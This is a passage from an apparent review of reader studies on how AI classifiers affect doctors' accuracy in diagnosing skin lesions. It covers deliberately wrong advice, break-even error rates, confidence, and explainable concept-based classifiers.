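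Real readers can do better than this formula by following the classifier more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In 2020 the average reader started 14.1 points below the classifier's balanced accuracy and gained 13.3 points, or 94% of the gap. Readers often kept a diagnosis that the classifier had not ranked first, so they must have been somewhat selective about when to switch.

The DermINO study is a useful test of this explanation because the same readers did two tasks. On five types of malignant or precancerous lesion, they started 26.4 points below the model and gained 20.7, closing 78% of the gap. When telling scalp psoriasis from seborrheic dermatitis, they started 13.5 points below it and gained 10.1, closing 75%. This suggests that the size of the gap largely determined the size of the gain.

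### Readiness to switch

Room to improve explains the results of Han and colleagues less well. Before seeing the advice, the public missed 52.4% of the cancers and the clinicians 22.6%, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, but the public's sensitivity rose 4.2 times as much as the clinicians'. The advice removed 76% of the public's misses and 42% of the clinicians'. Laypeople probably deferred to the network more readily. The cancers that clinicians miss are also likely to be difficult, and the network may have missed many of them too.

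The share of diagnoses that readers change is a poor measure of how ready they are to switch, because weaker readers disagree with a good classifier more often and so have more chances to switch. This applies to the 26.0% and 14.7% from 2020, and to PanDerm's reader study of 128 skin conditions, in which generalists changed 28.6% of their diagnoses and the dermatology group 12.9%. A fairer measure is how often readers switch when they disagree with the classifier. Tschandl and colleagues found that the least experienced readers tended to accept contradictory advice even when they were confident, and that experts did so less often, so readiness to switch probably contributed to the gradient in 2020.

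Experienced doctors can be very reluctant to adopt an AI's answer. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment with 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years' experience on average. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases. They abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 82 of 569 cases. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point with the AI's advice. More experienced dermatologists relied on the advice less, though the effect was small.

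To separate readiness to switch answers from room to improve, researchers need to count how often each group gets correct advice after a wrong answer and wrong advice after a correct one, and how often it switches in each case. Groups that switch at the same rates but get these cases in different proportions differ only in room to improve. If their switching rates differ, readiness matters as well.

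*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) is a reader study of throat disease. When the model was right, readers changed 94 of 536 answers from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. When it was wrong, they changed 5 of 264 from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong. The net gain was 56 correct answers in 800, or 7 percentage points. Less experienced readers switched to the model's answer in 44.8% of their disagreements with it, more often than experienced readers did. But differences between experience groups in how far readers came to agree with the model did not hold up in analyses that allowed for variation between individual readers. When a few dozen people give hundreds of answers, a difference between groups can look more certain than it is.

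### Regression to the mean

A reader's score on a small set of images reflects luck as well as skill. If 100 readers would all get 64% right in the long run, their scores on a batch of 28 images would still vary with a standard deviation of about 9 points. If researchers labelled the lower half "weak" and the upper half "strong" and then tested everyone on new images without advice, the weak group would appear to gain about 7 points and the strong group would appear to lose about 7. The effect is smaller when readers reconsider the same images seconds later, because they mostly repeat their answers, lucky and unlucky.

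Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, demonstrated the problem with 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. When the researchers measured unaided error and improvement on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add about 0.36 points of improvement. When they used separate cases for the two measurements, a method called split sampling, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited either, but the accuracy of the AI's predictions did.

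This explanation cannot account for Han's gap between laypeople and clinicians, or for the 2020 correlation, because Tschandl and colleagues grouped readers by the experience they had reported before the test. It may apply to PanDerm. If the researchers assigned competence levels using scores on the same images, the fall from 17 to 12 to 6 points would exaggerate the real gradient.

Yu's result suggests that years of practice are a poor guide to which specialists will benefit from AI. It doesn't show that experience never matters, because all the participants were radiologists and so differed much less in skill than a group that includes both laypeople and dermatologists.

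### Should confident experts ignore the advice?

Tschandl and colleagues also examined confidence, which they inferred from speed, counting an answer as confident if the reader gave it faster than that reader's own average. The 15 most experienced readers gained 13.4 points on their slower answers (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 20.6) and lost 0.7 points on their faster ones (−6.8 to 5.4). Their faster answers were usually right, which left little to correct.

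Readers were also less likely to change a diagnosis when they were confident in it. Overall, they changed 14.7% of their confident diagnoses and 37.5% of the others. When the classifier's first choice contradicted an expert's diagnosis, the expert switched in 29.8% of cases if confident and 53.9% if not. Dreiseitl and Binder had earlier found that confident dermatologists were less likely to follow the computer's advice.

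Tschandl and colleagues concluded that experts who are confident in a diagnosis should ignore the AI's advice or not use it at all. This rule would save time and avoid some needless changes of mind, but the evidence for it comes from only 15 people, and the researchers used the same answers to derive the rule and to support it. A quick answer is also an imperfect sign of confidence, since the reader may be rushing.

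The rule works only if readers' confidence is well calibrated, meaning that they are right about as often as they expect to be. Even then, an expert whose confident answers are right 90% of the time would do better to follow a classifier that is right 96% of the time on the same lesions. The rule therefore has to be checked again whenever classifiers improve.

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) provides a better measure of confidence. Dermatologists at eight German university hospitals examined patients with suspicious lesions and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the dermatologists' diagnoses with those of ADAE, an open-source algorithm that distinguishes melanoma from other lesions.

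| Dermatologist's confidence | Lesions | Dermatologists' balanced accuracy | ADAE's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36 | 50.8% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 111 | 58.8% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 424 | 66.2% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 575 | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| 5 (highest) | 425 | 89.9% | 82.0% |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose closely with their confidence, and they beat the algorithm only when they were most confident. This partly supports the rule, but some of the "dermatologists" had not yet completed board certification. The study also compared them with the algorithm and did not test how they responded to its advice.

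Balanced accuracy, however, does not show how errors divide between missed melanomas and false alarms, which matters to patients. At the highest confidence level, the dermatologists missed about 32 of 259 melanomas and the algorithm about 15. The dermatologists raised about 13 false alarms among the 166 other lesions, and the algorithm about 50. Following the algorithm instead of the confident dermatologist would have found 17 more melanomas and raised 37 more false alarms. That is worthwhile for a clinic that considers a missed melanoma more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The study enrolled only lesions that doctors went on to excise, and 61% of those in this group were melanomas. Melanomas are much rarer among ordinary moles, so each extra melanoma found there would come with many more false alarms, and the argument for ignoring the algorithm would be stronger.

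Confidence doesn't protect readers from mistakes they don't know they make. In 2020 the net gain was 31.5 points for pigmented actinic keratoses, compared with 13.3 overall. Tschandl and colleagues suspect that people concentrate on the lesion and overlook the sun-damaged skin around it, which is a clue to the diagnosis. A reader with this habit could repeatedly misdiagnose such lesions with confidence.

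A better rule would probably consider the classifier's confidence as well as the reader's. Heinlein and colleagues also grouped the lesions by how confident ADAE was. For the 232 lesions where it was most confident, its balanced accuracy was 97.9% and the dermatologists' was 92.8%. For the 240 where it was least confident, its balanced accuracy was 52.6% and the dermatologists' was 62.4%. Confident experts would therefore have reason to reconsider when an algorithm gives a different diagnosis with high confidence, but little reason when its confidence is low.

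This works only if the program's confidence is informative, and for some programs it is not. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, asked three inexpensive general-purpose models to rate their confidence in their answers. The ratings were poorly calibrated, and Dolphin and Knowles advise against using them as thresholds in the clinic.

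## Reader experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Readers who have learned to rely on a classifier that is right 80% of the time may also follow its advice on the one image in five that it gets wrong. Ordinary reader studies measure this risk poorly because they include few wrong predictions and the researchers can't control which images receive them. Some researchers have therefore altered the advice themselves to choose which images receive a wrong answer. This is usually called faulty advice.

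### The altered-advice experiment of 2020

Tschandl and colleagues added such a test to their work on DermaChallenge. It ran from 15 January to 18 February 2020 with 155 readers, and multiclass probabilities were the only form of advice. The researchers wanted to imitate a classifier that meets images unlike those in its training data, as can happen in a new clinic, or (a more remote possibility) one that an attacker has manipulated. The test worked as follows:

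1. The classifier computed its seven probabilities for images from the 2018 ISIC test set.
2. For some images on which the correct diagnosis had the highest probability, the researchers switched the percentages so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis came out on top.
3. They assembled batches of 17 images. Seven, one for each diagnosis, kept the classifier's real probabilities, and two had altered ones. The other eight were pictures that patients had taken of their own lesions for an earlier telemedicine trial.
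4. As in the main experiment, readers answered before and after seeing the percentages. The researchers did not tell them where the images came from or that some of the percentages were false.

In an invented case, a melanoma that the classifier had rated at 82% might appear on the reader's screen as a dermatofibroma at 82%.

Compared with having no advice, the median reader gained 9.5 percentage points in accuracy with the real probabilities and lost 6.3 points with the altered ones. The altered probabilities lowered accuracy in every experience group, from readers with less than a year of dermoscopy to those with more than ten years. However, the most experienced group had only 14 members and each batch contained only two altered images, so the results don't reliably show which group lost most.

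The result is good evidence that false percentages lead people to abandon right answers. Readers had looked at the same picture moments before, so only the advice was new, and a second look alone should improve their answers if it has any effect. The result is much weaker evidence of how much harm a real classifier's mistakes would do.

### How random errors differ from natural ones

Tschandl and colleagues altered the advice only on images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly. A classifier's own mistakes fall on other images, which tend to be hard for people too. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues trained five convolutional networks on the 2019 ISIC images and selected images that all five got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed 190 of these and 80 that all five networks got right. Their agreement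 with the true diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the hard ones. They also agreed less with one another on the hard images. Poor image quality accounts for part of this, but the dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise inadequate.

Images that five networks all misclassify are an extreme selection, and a single classifier will also make mistakes on easier ones. Still, wrong advice cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one if the reader would have been wrong anyway, so altering advice at random exaggerates the damage. Switching the percentages probably exaggerates it further, because the wrong diagnosis presumably gets the high figure that the right one had, whereas classifiers often give lower confidence to their own mistakes.

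Plausibility has the opposite effect. A random wrong diagnosis can be absurd, such as calling an ordinary brown mole a vascular lesion, and a dermatologist will dismiss it. A natural mistake is more likely to involve lesions that look alike, so it is harder to reject. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

The researchers also fixed the share of deliberate errors in advance, at two altered images in 17, so it does not show how often a system fails in use. Readers probably saw more wrong advice than that, since the classifier was right on only 53.9% of all the telemedicine pictures. Readers also had little chance to learn that something was wrong, whereas a system that broke down in a clinic would make repeated errors that its users might notice.

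It is uncertain how quickly readers would notice that an AI's advice had become less accurate. The closest evidence comes from chess. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from players who received advice over 30 trials. For one group, the accuracy of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth trial. That group's share of good moves dropped from 69.6% to 20.8% over the next five trials, then rose to 32.8% in the last five, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

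### Dermatologists facing a classifier's own mistakes

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Brinker and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed early study of natural errors. In the summer of 2019, 12 board-certified dermatologists from nine German university hospitals each classified dermoscopic images of 50 melanomas and 50 nevi, all confirmed by biopsy. They later saw each image again with their earlier answer, an AI classifier's diagnosis and its confidence from 0% to 100%. The researchers told them beforehand that the classifier was right about 80% of the time.

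Average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, while the classifier alone scored 81.9%. Nearly all the gain came from sensitivity, which rose from 59.4% to 74.6%. The table divides the images by who was right at first. The figures are averages over the 12 dermatologists.

| Classifier | Dermatologist alone | Share of images | Dermatologist switched | Classifier's displayed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
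| Right | Right | 55% | 0% | 74.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 27% | 46% | 65.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 39% | 32.9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8% | 1% | 35.8% |

The dermatologists gave up a right answer in 39% of cases where the classifier was wrong, and corrected a wrong answer in 46% of cases where it was right. They improved overall mainly because cases where only the classifier was right were more than twice as common as cases where only they were right. Both rates are imprecise because only 12 dermatologists took part. All 12 were also co-authors of the study, so they may have taken more care than the average clinician.

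The net gain does not reflect the harm shown in the last row. When the dermatologists and the classifier were both wrong, the dermatologists' average confidence in their answers rose from 62.3% to 69.8%. Their accuracy on these images stayed at zero, but a doctor who is more confident that a melanoma is a nevus is less likely to remove it or ask a colleague.

The errors in Chanda and colleagues' study of CORA also occurred naturally rather than being planted. Physicians gave up a right answer for the program's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases (35%), close to the 39% in the German study even though the questions were in writing.

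### Later experiments that set the error rate

Küper used random errors, as Tschandl and colleagues had, but asked a simpler question. Dermatologists rated 24 lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant, and the simulated AI was wrong on five chosen at random. It placed its marker between 15% and 25% from the end of the scale whether it was right or wrong, so the display gave no sign of which advice was wrong. According to Liu's reanalysis, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9% on the five lesions with wrong advice and rose by about three percentage points on the other 19.

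General practitioners were far easier to mislead in an online survey by Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*. Fifty GPs, most with under five years' experience, diagnosed ten lesions from pictures and short patient histories, then saw a fictitious AI's diagnoses. The AI was right on eight lesions, but it called one benign lesion malignant and one malignant lesion benign. After the GPs saw the AI's diagnoses, their correct diagnoses of these two lesions fell from 46% to 22%, and their correct management plans from 54% to 25%.

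Because the study used only two lesions, the result depends heavily on which two the researchers picked. The GPs also knew they were in a simulation, with no patient at risk. Even so, the fall is large, and half of it involves the dangerous kind of error, in which the advice wrongly reassures a doctor about a cancer.

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, removed errors from a classifier's advice rather than adding them. The experiment used pictures of 46 mostly inflammatory skin diseases, and physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses before seeing one suggestion. Some physicians saw suggestions from a real classifier that was right on 47% of images. Others saw its suggestions after the researchers had replaced a random 65% of the wrong ones with correct ones, which raised accuracy to 84% and left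 only errors the classifier had actually made.

In this experiment, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 1.2 percentage points among both dermatologists and primary care physicians, and neither drop was statistically significant. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But they had few correct diagnoses to replace, because without help, dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right only 27% of the time on the eight main diseases, and primary care physicians' only 13%.

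### When advice still helps on average

These results raise the question of how often a classifier can be wrong before its users would do better without it. Let *q* be the share of cases on which the advice is wrong. On the other cases, a share of 1 − *q*, right advice raises accuracy by some average amount, the gain when right. On the wrong ones accuracy falls by the loss when wrong. Weighting each change by how often it occurs gives the overall effect, and advice helps on average if

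**(1 − q) × gain when right > q × loss when wrong**

Solving for *q* gives the break-even error rate, which is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

In an invented example, doctors gain 12 points when the advice is right and lose 20 when it is wrong. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of cases, they gain 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points overall. If it is wrong on 40%, they lose 0.8 points. They break even at an error rate of 12 ÷ (12 + 20), or 37.5%.

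The 20-point loss could arise if doctors, without advice, are right on 60% of the images that come with wrong advice, and then give up a third of those correct answers. If the classifier's mistakes fell on harder images, where doctors are right only 30% of the time, giving up a third of their correct answers would lower their accuracy by 10 points. The break-even error rate would then be 12 ÷ 22, or about 55%. An experiment that places errors at random can therefore make a classifier look less useful than it would be with its natural errors.

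The two medians from 2020 can't be used in the formula. They would give 9.5 ÷ 15.8, or 60%, which would imply that advice could be wrong more often than right and still help. The 9.5 points are a net result, because the unaltered advice included the classifier's own mistakes, but the formula needs the gain from correct advice alone. It also needs averages, because medians can't be weighted and added in the same way. Three readers who lose 0, 6 and 60 points, for example, have a median loss of 6 but an average loss of 22.

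Other studies report enough detail for a proper calculation. The table's last column gives the formula's result for the changes in the two columns before it. For the German study, those changes come from rounded averages. The row for Xu and colleagues covers the members of the public who saw a plain prediction with its confidence.

| Study | Readers | Error rate in the study | Advice right | Advice wrong | Break-even error rate |
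|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maron and colleagues | 12 dermatologists | 18% | +15 points | −22 points | 41% |
| Küper | 223 dermatologists | 21% | +3.1 points | −7.1 points | 31% |
| Micocci and colleagues | 50 GPs | 20% | +14.4 points | −24 points | 38% |
| Xu and colleagues | Members of the public | 17% | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 37% |

In each study, wrong advice hurt more than correct advice helped, and advice would have stopped helping once it was wrong between 30% and 40% of the time. These break-even rates varied less than the gains and losses behind them. Küper's dermatologists mostly ignored the advice, so their gains and losses were small, while the GPs followed it and had large ones.

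Groh and colleagues found an exception in the weaker of their systems, which was wrong on 53% of images but still raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnosis from 27% to 36%, and that of primary care physicians from 13% to 22%. This fits the formula, because readers who start with low accuracy have many wrong diagnoses that good advice can correct and few right ones that bad advice can spoil. The break-even rates in the table therefore apply to fairly easy tasks with few possible answers.

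The calculation assumes that people would respond to a worse classifier as they did to the one in the study, which is doubtful. Groh and colleagues used two systems that made identical suggestions on 236 images. Dermatologists changed their list of diagnoses in 40% of these cases with the weaker system and 47% with the stronger. Primary care physicians did so in 54% and 61%. Nobody had told the participants how accurate their system was, but they saw the correct diagnosis after each image and evidently adjusted how much they relied on the system. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, which a clinic would not do.

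### Remedies with data from skin studies

In all the image experiments above, readers made their own diagnosis before they saw the advice, and most groups still lost accuracy when the advice was wrong. This precaution may well have limited the loss, but none of these studies had a comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so the size of any protection is unknown.

Whether it helps to tell users that the system makes mistakes hasn't been properly tested either. Both the German dermatologists in 2019 and Küper's participants knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time. When they were right and it was wrong, the dermatologists deferred to it in 39% of cases and Küper's participants in 14%. Readers can't work out from an average accuracy which answers to doubt. Groh and colleagues warned their physicians only that the model was "not perfectly accurate". The small losses in their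 experiment could be partly due to that warning, the feedback after every image or the difficulty of the task.

Showing the classifier's uncertainty looks more promising in theory. In the German study, its displayed confidence averaged 71.7% when it was right and 34.8% when it was wrong, but readers made little use of this difference. When they disagreed with the classifier, its confidence averaged 63.3% in cases where they switched to its answer and 53.7% where they did not. Switching only at high confidence would probably have prevented many of the bad changes, though the averages don't show how many good ones it would also have prevented. The dermatologists received their results halfway through the AI-assisted part, and afterwards they followed the classifier in 49% of disagreements, up from 38%. Their accuracy improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

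In Küper's study, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the advice in general and were somewhat less likely to abandon a right answer. Among the GPs, those who regularly used a dermatoscope were better at rejecting the wrong advice, but only five of the 50 counted as resistant, which is too few to base a training policy on.

Any measure that makes people more sceptical in general will also lead them to reject advice that is right. Groh and colleagues measured this incidentally when they varied the order of three buttons. Physicians replaced their leading diagnosis nine percentage points less often when "keep my differential" was at the top and "update my top prediction" at the bottom than when the order was reversed. The accuracy of their final leading diagnosis was also 12 points lower for dermatologists and seven points lower for primary care physicians. Liu found the same trade-off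 among 244 non-experts who dated works of art with an AI's help. Those who best resisted wrong advice tended to score worse when the advice was right. The relationship was weaker among Küper's dermatologists, who had gained little from right advice.

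## Reader experiments with explanations in dermatologists' terms

The experiments with wrong advice suggest that readers seldom know which of a classifier's answers to doubt. An explanation might help, because a dermatologist who knows the reasons for a diagnosis can check them against the lesion. Systems that give reasons with their predictions are called explainable AI (XAI). Allen and colleagues found 26 papers on XAI for skin cancer from 2019 to 2024, but only eight examined how people interact with the explanations. Most of the 26 explained predictions with images, and the most common image method was a heatmap called Grad-CAM.

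### What a heatmap leaves out

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) marks the parts of a picture that pushed a network towards its diagnosis. The software works in four steps:

1. It takes the output of the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. ResNet50, a common network with 50 layers, reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to grids of 7 by 7 cells.
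2. For each pattern, it calculates how much the score for the diagnosis would change if the pattern were slightly stronger. The average over the grid is the pattern's weight.
3. In each cell, it multiplies the strength of every pattern by that pattern's weight, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero.
4. It enlarges the grid of totals to the size of the picture and colours it.

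If a cell has strength 4 for a pattern with weight 0.5 and strength 5 for a pattern with weight −0.2, its heat is (4 × 0.5) + (5 × −0.2) = 1. Another cell could have the same heat from different patterns, because step 3 keeps only the total. A hot area may therefore come from a sign of melanoma, the edge of a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the problem that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's diagnosis but not why. They argue that this gap encourages confirmation bias. If the map highlights the lower left of a suspected melanoma and a dermatologist finds a suspicious structure there, the dermatologist will assume that the network responded to that structure, which the map cannot confirm. If the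 area contains nothing suspicious, the dermatologist cannot tell what the diagnosis is based on.

The dermatologists who advised the project also complained that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion, so they had to keep switching between two versions of the picture. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, heatmaps added less than one percentage point to laypeople's gain from the plain prediction.

### A classifier that names what it finds

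Chanda and colleagues tried to close the gap with a concept-based classifier, which first detects features that dermatologists already use and then derives the diagnosis from them. They asked 14 board-certified dermatologists to annotate all 3,611 images of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and nevi in HAM10000, covering 1,981 lesions. The annotators knew the true diagnosis and justified it by choosing features from a fixed list and outlining where each one appeared. One dermatologist annotated every image and the other 13 annotated 200 to 300 lesions each, so every lesion had at least two annotators. The researchers kept any feature that at least one annotator chose.

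The list has ten features that point to melanoma and eight that point to a nevus. Several of them form contrasting pairs.

| What the dermatologist examines | Points to melanoma | Points to a nevus |
|---|---|---|
| Radial lines or finger-like projections at the edge | Along part of the edge | All the way round |
| Blood vessels | Several types | One type |
| Parallel lines on palms and soles | On the ridges of the skin | In the furrows |
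| Pigment at the scar of an earlier excision | Extends beyond the scar | Does not extend beyond it |

Other melanoma features, such as grey patterns, white lines, and black dots near the edge of the lesion, have no counterpart. The nevus entry "melanoma simulator" hardly counts as a feature because it doesn't refer to a particular structure.

During training, the loss function penalised the network for detecting the wrong features and for relying on the wrong parts of the image. To measure the second error, the researchers compared the network's Grad-CAM map for each feature with the dermatologists' outlines. They calculated the overlap as a Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For example, two 100-pixel regions that share 60 pixels have a Dice coefficient of 0.6. The penalty for poor overlap had ten times the weight of the penalty for wrong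 features.

The program diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. That threshold gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, and it resembles the seven-point checklist that dermatologists use. The reader sees the diagnosis, the names of the features and an outline around the area that mattered most for each one. The reader also sees the words "strong evidence" for a feature if its corrected probability is above 70%, and "some evidence" otherwise. The correction brings the program's probabilities closer to how often it is right.

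A dermatologist can check this kind of explanation. If the program diagnoses melanoma because of grey patterns and black dots, but the dermatologist sees no grey in the outlined area, only one feature is left, which is too few for melanoma under the program's own rule. The outlines still come from Grad-CAM, though, and the network might be responding to something that merely tends to accompany grey patterns. The explanation shows how the features lead to the diagnosis, but not how the network gets from the pixels to the features.

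The explanations did not make the program less accurate. On 200 test lesions, half of them melanomas, its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ResNet50 the researchers trained without annotations. It also concentrated more on the lesion. On average, its Grad-CAM values were 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network.

### Three rounds with 116 clinicians

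Between July and December 2022, 116 clinicians completed a study with this program: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse who specialised in skin cancer screening. Each diagnosed 15 images, of which one was a repeat and the rest were half melanomas and half nevi. They went through the images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds:

1. The clinicians worked alone. They gave a diagnosis, chose and outlined the features that supported it, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10.
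2. They saw the same images with the program's diagnosis but no explanation. They rated their confidence again, and also their trust in the program's decision.
3. They saw the same images with the diagnosis and the explanation, and gave both ratings.

The researchers told the clinicians the program's sensitivity and specificity, but not that the images were the same each time. Seven of the 116 had joined from a pilot study and skipped the first round, so the comparison between rounds 1 and 2 covers 109 people. The table's average confidence and trust ratings are recalculated from the separate averages Chanda and colleagues give for the program's certain and uncertain predictions.

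| Measure | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the program | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the program was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust (1 to 10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The program's diagnosis helped, but the explanation added only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same. The clinicians' average remained well below the program's 81%.

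Explanations may have changed decisions about excision in ways that the accuracy figures don't show. The clinicians could answer "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)", but the researchers scored both nevus answers as "nevus". A clinician who called a melanoma a nevus but chose to remove it would therefore be counted as wrong, even though the patient would have got the right treatment.

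Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, both statistically significant increases. These relative changes look surprisingly large because the average ratings rose by only about 3.5%. The difference is probably because the researchers calculated the percentage change for each image and then averaged the percentages. By that method, a rating that rises from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and one that falls from 4 to 2 counts as −50%, which average to +25% although the sum of the ratings has not changed. The increases are probably real, but they amount to about a quarter of a point each on a ten-point scale.

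Clinicians' trust was much higher when they agreed with the program's prediction (7.55 on average) than when they disagreed (4.80). Trust did not depend on the program's certainty, averaging 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones in the third round, when the text included whether the evidence was strong. Clinicians were only slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the program was certain (7.82) than when it was uncertain (7.69).

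The researchers also used the Dice coefficient to compare the features that clinicians had chosen in the first round with those the program detected. The average overlap was low, at 0.27, about the same as the 0.28 between pairs of clinicians. When the clinician and the program both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians tended to trust the program slightly more when the overlap was greater (correlation 0.23). For nevi the correlation was slightly negative (−0.1). Chanda and colleagues attribute this to the "melanoma simulator" entry. One annotator had chosen it for most of the nevi, so it became the program's most frequent reason for diagnosing a nevus, and many clinicians disagreed with that reason.

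Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2), whereas weaker readers usually gain most. This would make sense if only people who know the features can check them. But clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy, whose accuracy fell most, had also scored highest in the second round, so regression to the mean may explain part of the result.

### The eye-tracking study

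Between December 2023 and June 2024, the same research group, at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, repeated the comparison while recording where the readers looked. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 76 dermatologists who each diagnosed 16 images, half melanomas and half nevi. The dermatologists first saw the images with the program's diagnosis. At least two weeks later they saw them again, in the same order, with both the diagnosis and an explanation. There was no round without the program's help. Webcams tracked the eyes of 51 participants at their own computers, and the other 25 wore a dedicated eye-tracking device.

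| Group | Dermatologists | AI diagnosis only | With explanation | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 3.2 points | 0.018 |
| Dedicated device | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 2.3 points | 0.31 |
| Both | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 points | 0.013 |

The gain was statistically significant overall but not in the group with the dedicated device. That group was half the size of the other and its gain was only slightly smaller, so its result isn't evidence that the explanations failed there. The effect is modest either way. Each of the 16 answers counts for 6.25 percentage points, so the average dermatologist improved by less than half an answer.

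Chanda and colleagues offer three reasons why the explanations helped this time but not in 2022. The first is that the dermatologists only had to diagnose, without also rating their confidence and trust, which is plausible but untested. The second is that the display showed only the program's most confident explanation, whereas in 2022 readers might see several, including weak ones. This is also plausible, since a single strong feature is quicker to check and more likely to be right.

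Their remaining reason is that the program was better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its test images compared with 81% before. A better program should raise accuracy with or without explanations, so this reason is incomplete. It could hold if explanations mainly make people agree with the program more often, because extra agreement helps more when the program is right more often.

The improved program's explanations are less closely tied to its diagnoses than those of the 2022 version. To learn from images without annotations, the network gained a separate output for the diagnosis alongside its output for the features. As Chanda and colleagues describe it, the diagnosis no longer follows from the rule of two melanoma features, so the features the program names may well be present but are no longer guaranteed to determine the diagnosis.

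The two gains may also differ only by chance. The p-values imply a standard error of about 1.1 points for the gain of 2.8 and about 0.9 for the earlier gain of 0.9. The difference of 1.9 points between them has a standard error of about 1.4, so it could easily arise by chance. If the explanations add one or two points of accuracy, one study of this size would often find a significant gain and another would not.

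Both studies have a design weakness. The explanations always came last, so any benefit from seeing the images again or getting used to the program counts as a benefit of the explanations. Chanda and colleagues reply that radiologists remember medical images poorly and that dermatologists are probably similar. This addresses memory for particular images but not practice, although the dermatologists received no correct answers to learn from. Tiredness or boredom could also have made the explanations look less helpful. Giving half the participants the explanations first would have settled the matter. The lists of credited participants in the two studies also overlap, so some dermatologists may already have known the list of features.

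Eye tracking showed that dermatologists made more fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one point) per image when their diagnosis differed from the program's, both without explanations (19.6 against 14.2) and with them (22.7 against 16.7). Chanda and colleagues take this as a sign of greater mental effort, but disagreement is probably more common on difficult images, which people would study for longer anyway. The increase in fixations when explanations were shown is less informative, since there was more on the screen to look at.

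More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, as earlier eye-tracking research would suggest. But experience had no relationship with the gain from explanations (correlation −0.08), unlike in the 2022 study. The later study measured experience by years as a dermatologist, and the 2022 study measured it by involvement in dermoscopy. Someone with 20 years in practice may seldom use a dermatoscope, so the results do not necessarily conflict. However, the 2022 correlation was weak enough to be a chance finding, and nobody has confirmed it.

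### Letting clinicians correct the features

A clinician who sees that the program has detected a feature wrongly could be allowed to correct it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 doctors who had expertise in dermatology. The researchers' program estimates the presence of 22 features, such as plaque and scale, as values from 0 to 1. A small second network converts these values into a verdict of malignant or not. Each feature had a slider, and moving it updated the verdict at once. The researchers call such a change an intervention.

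Each doctor judged ten photographs showing either a melanoma or a seborrheic keratosis. The program was right on 70% of the photographs and the doctors on 78.3%. Nobody judged the photographs without the program, so the study cannot show whether the features helped. Seven doctors used the sliders and made 93 changes, but only 14 of these altered the program's diagnosis. Doctors who used the sliders were right about as often (78.6%) as those who did not (78.0%). One group also saw saliency maps and was right more often than the other (81.7% against 75.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant with so few people.

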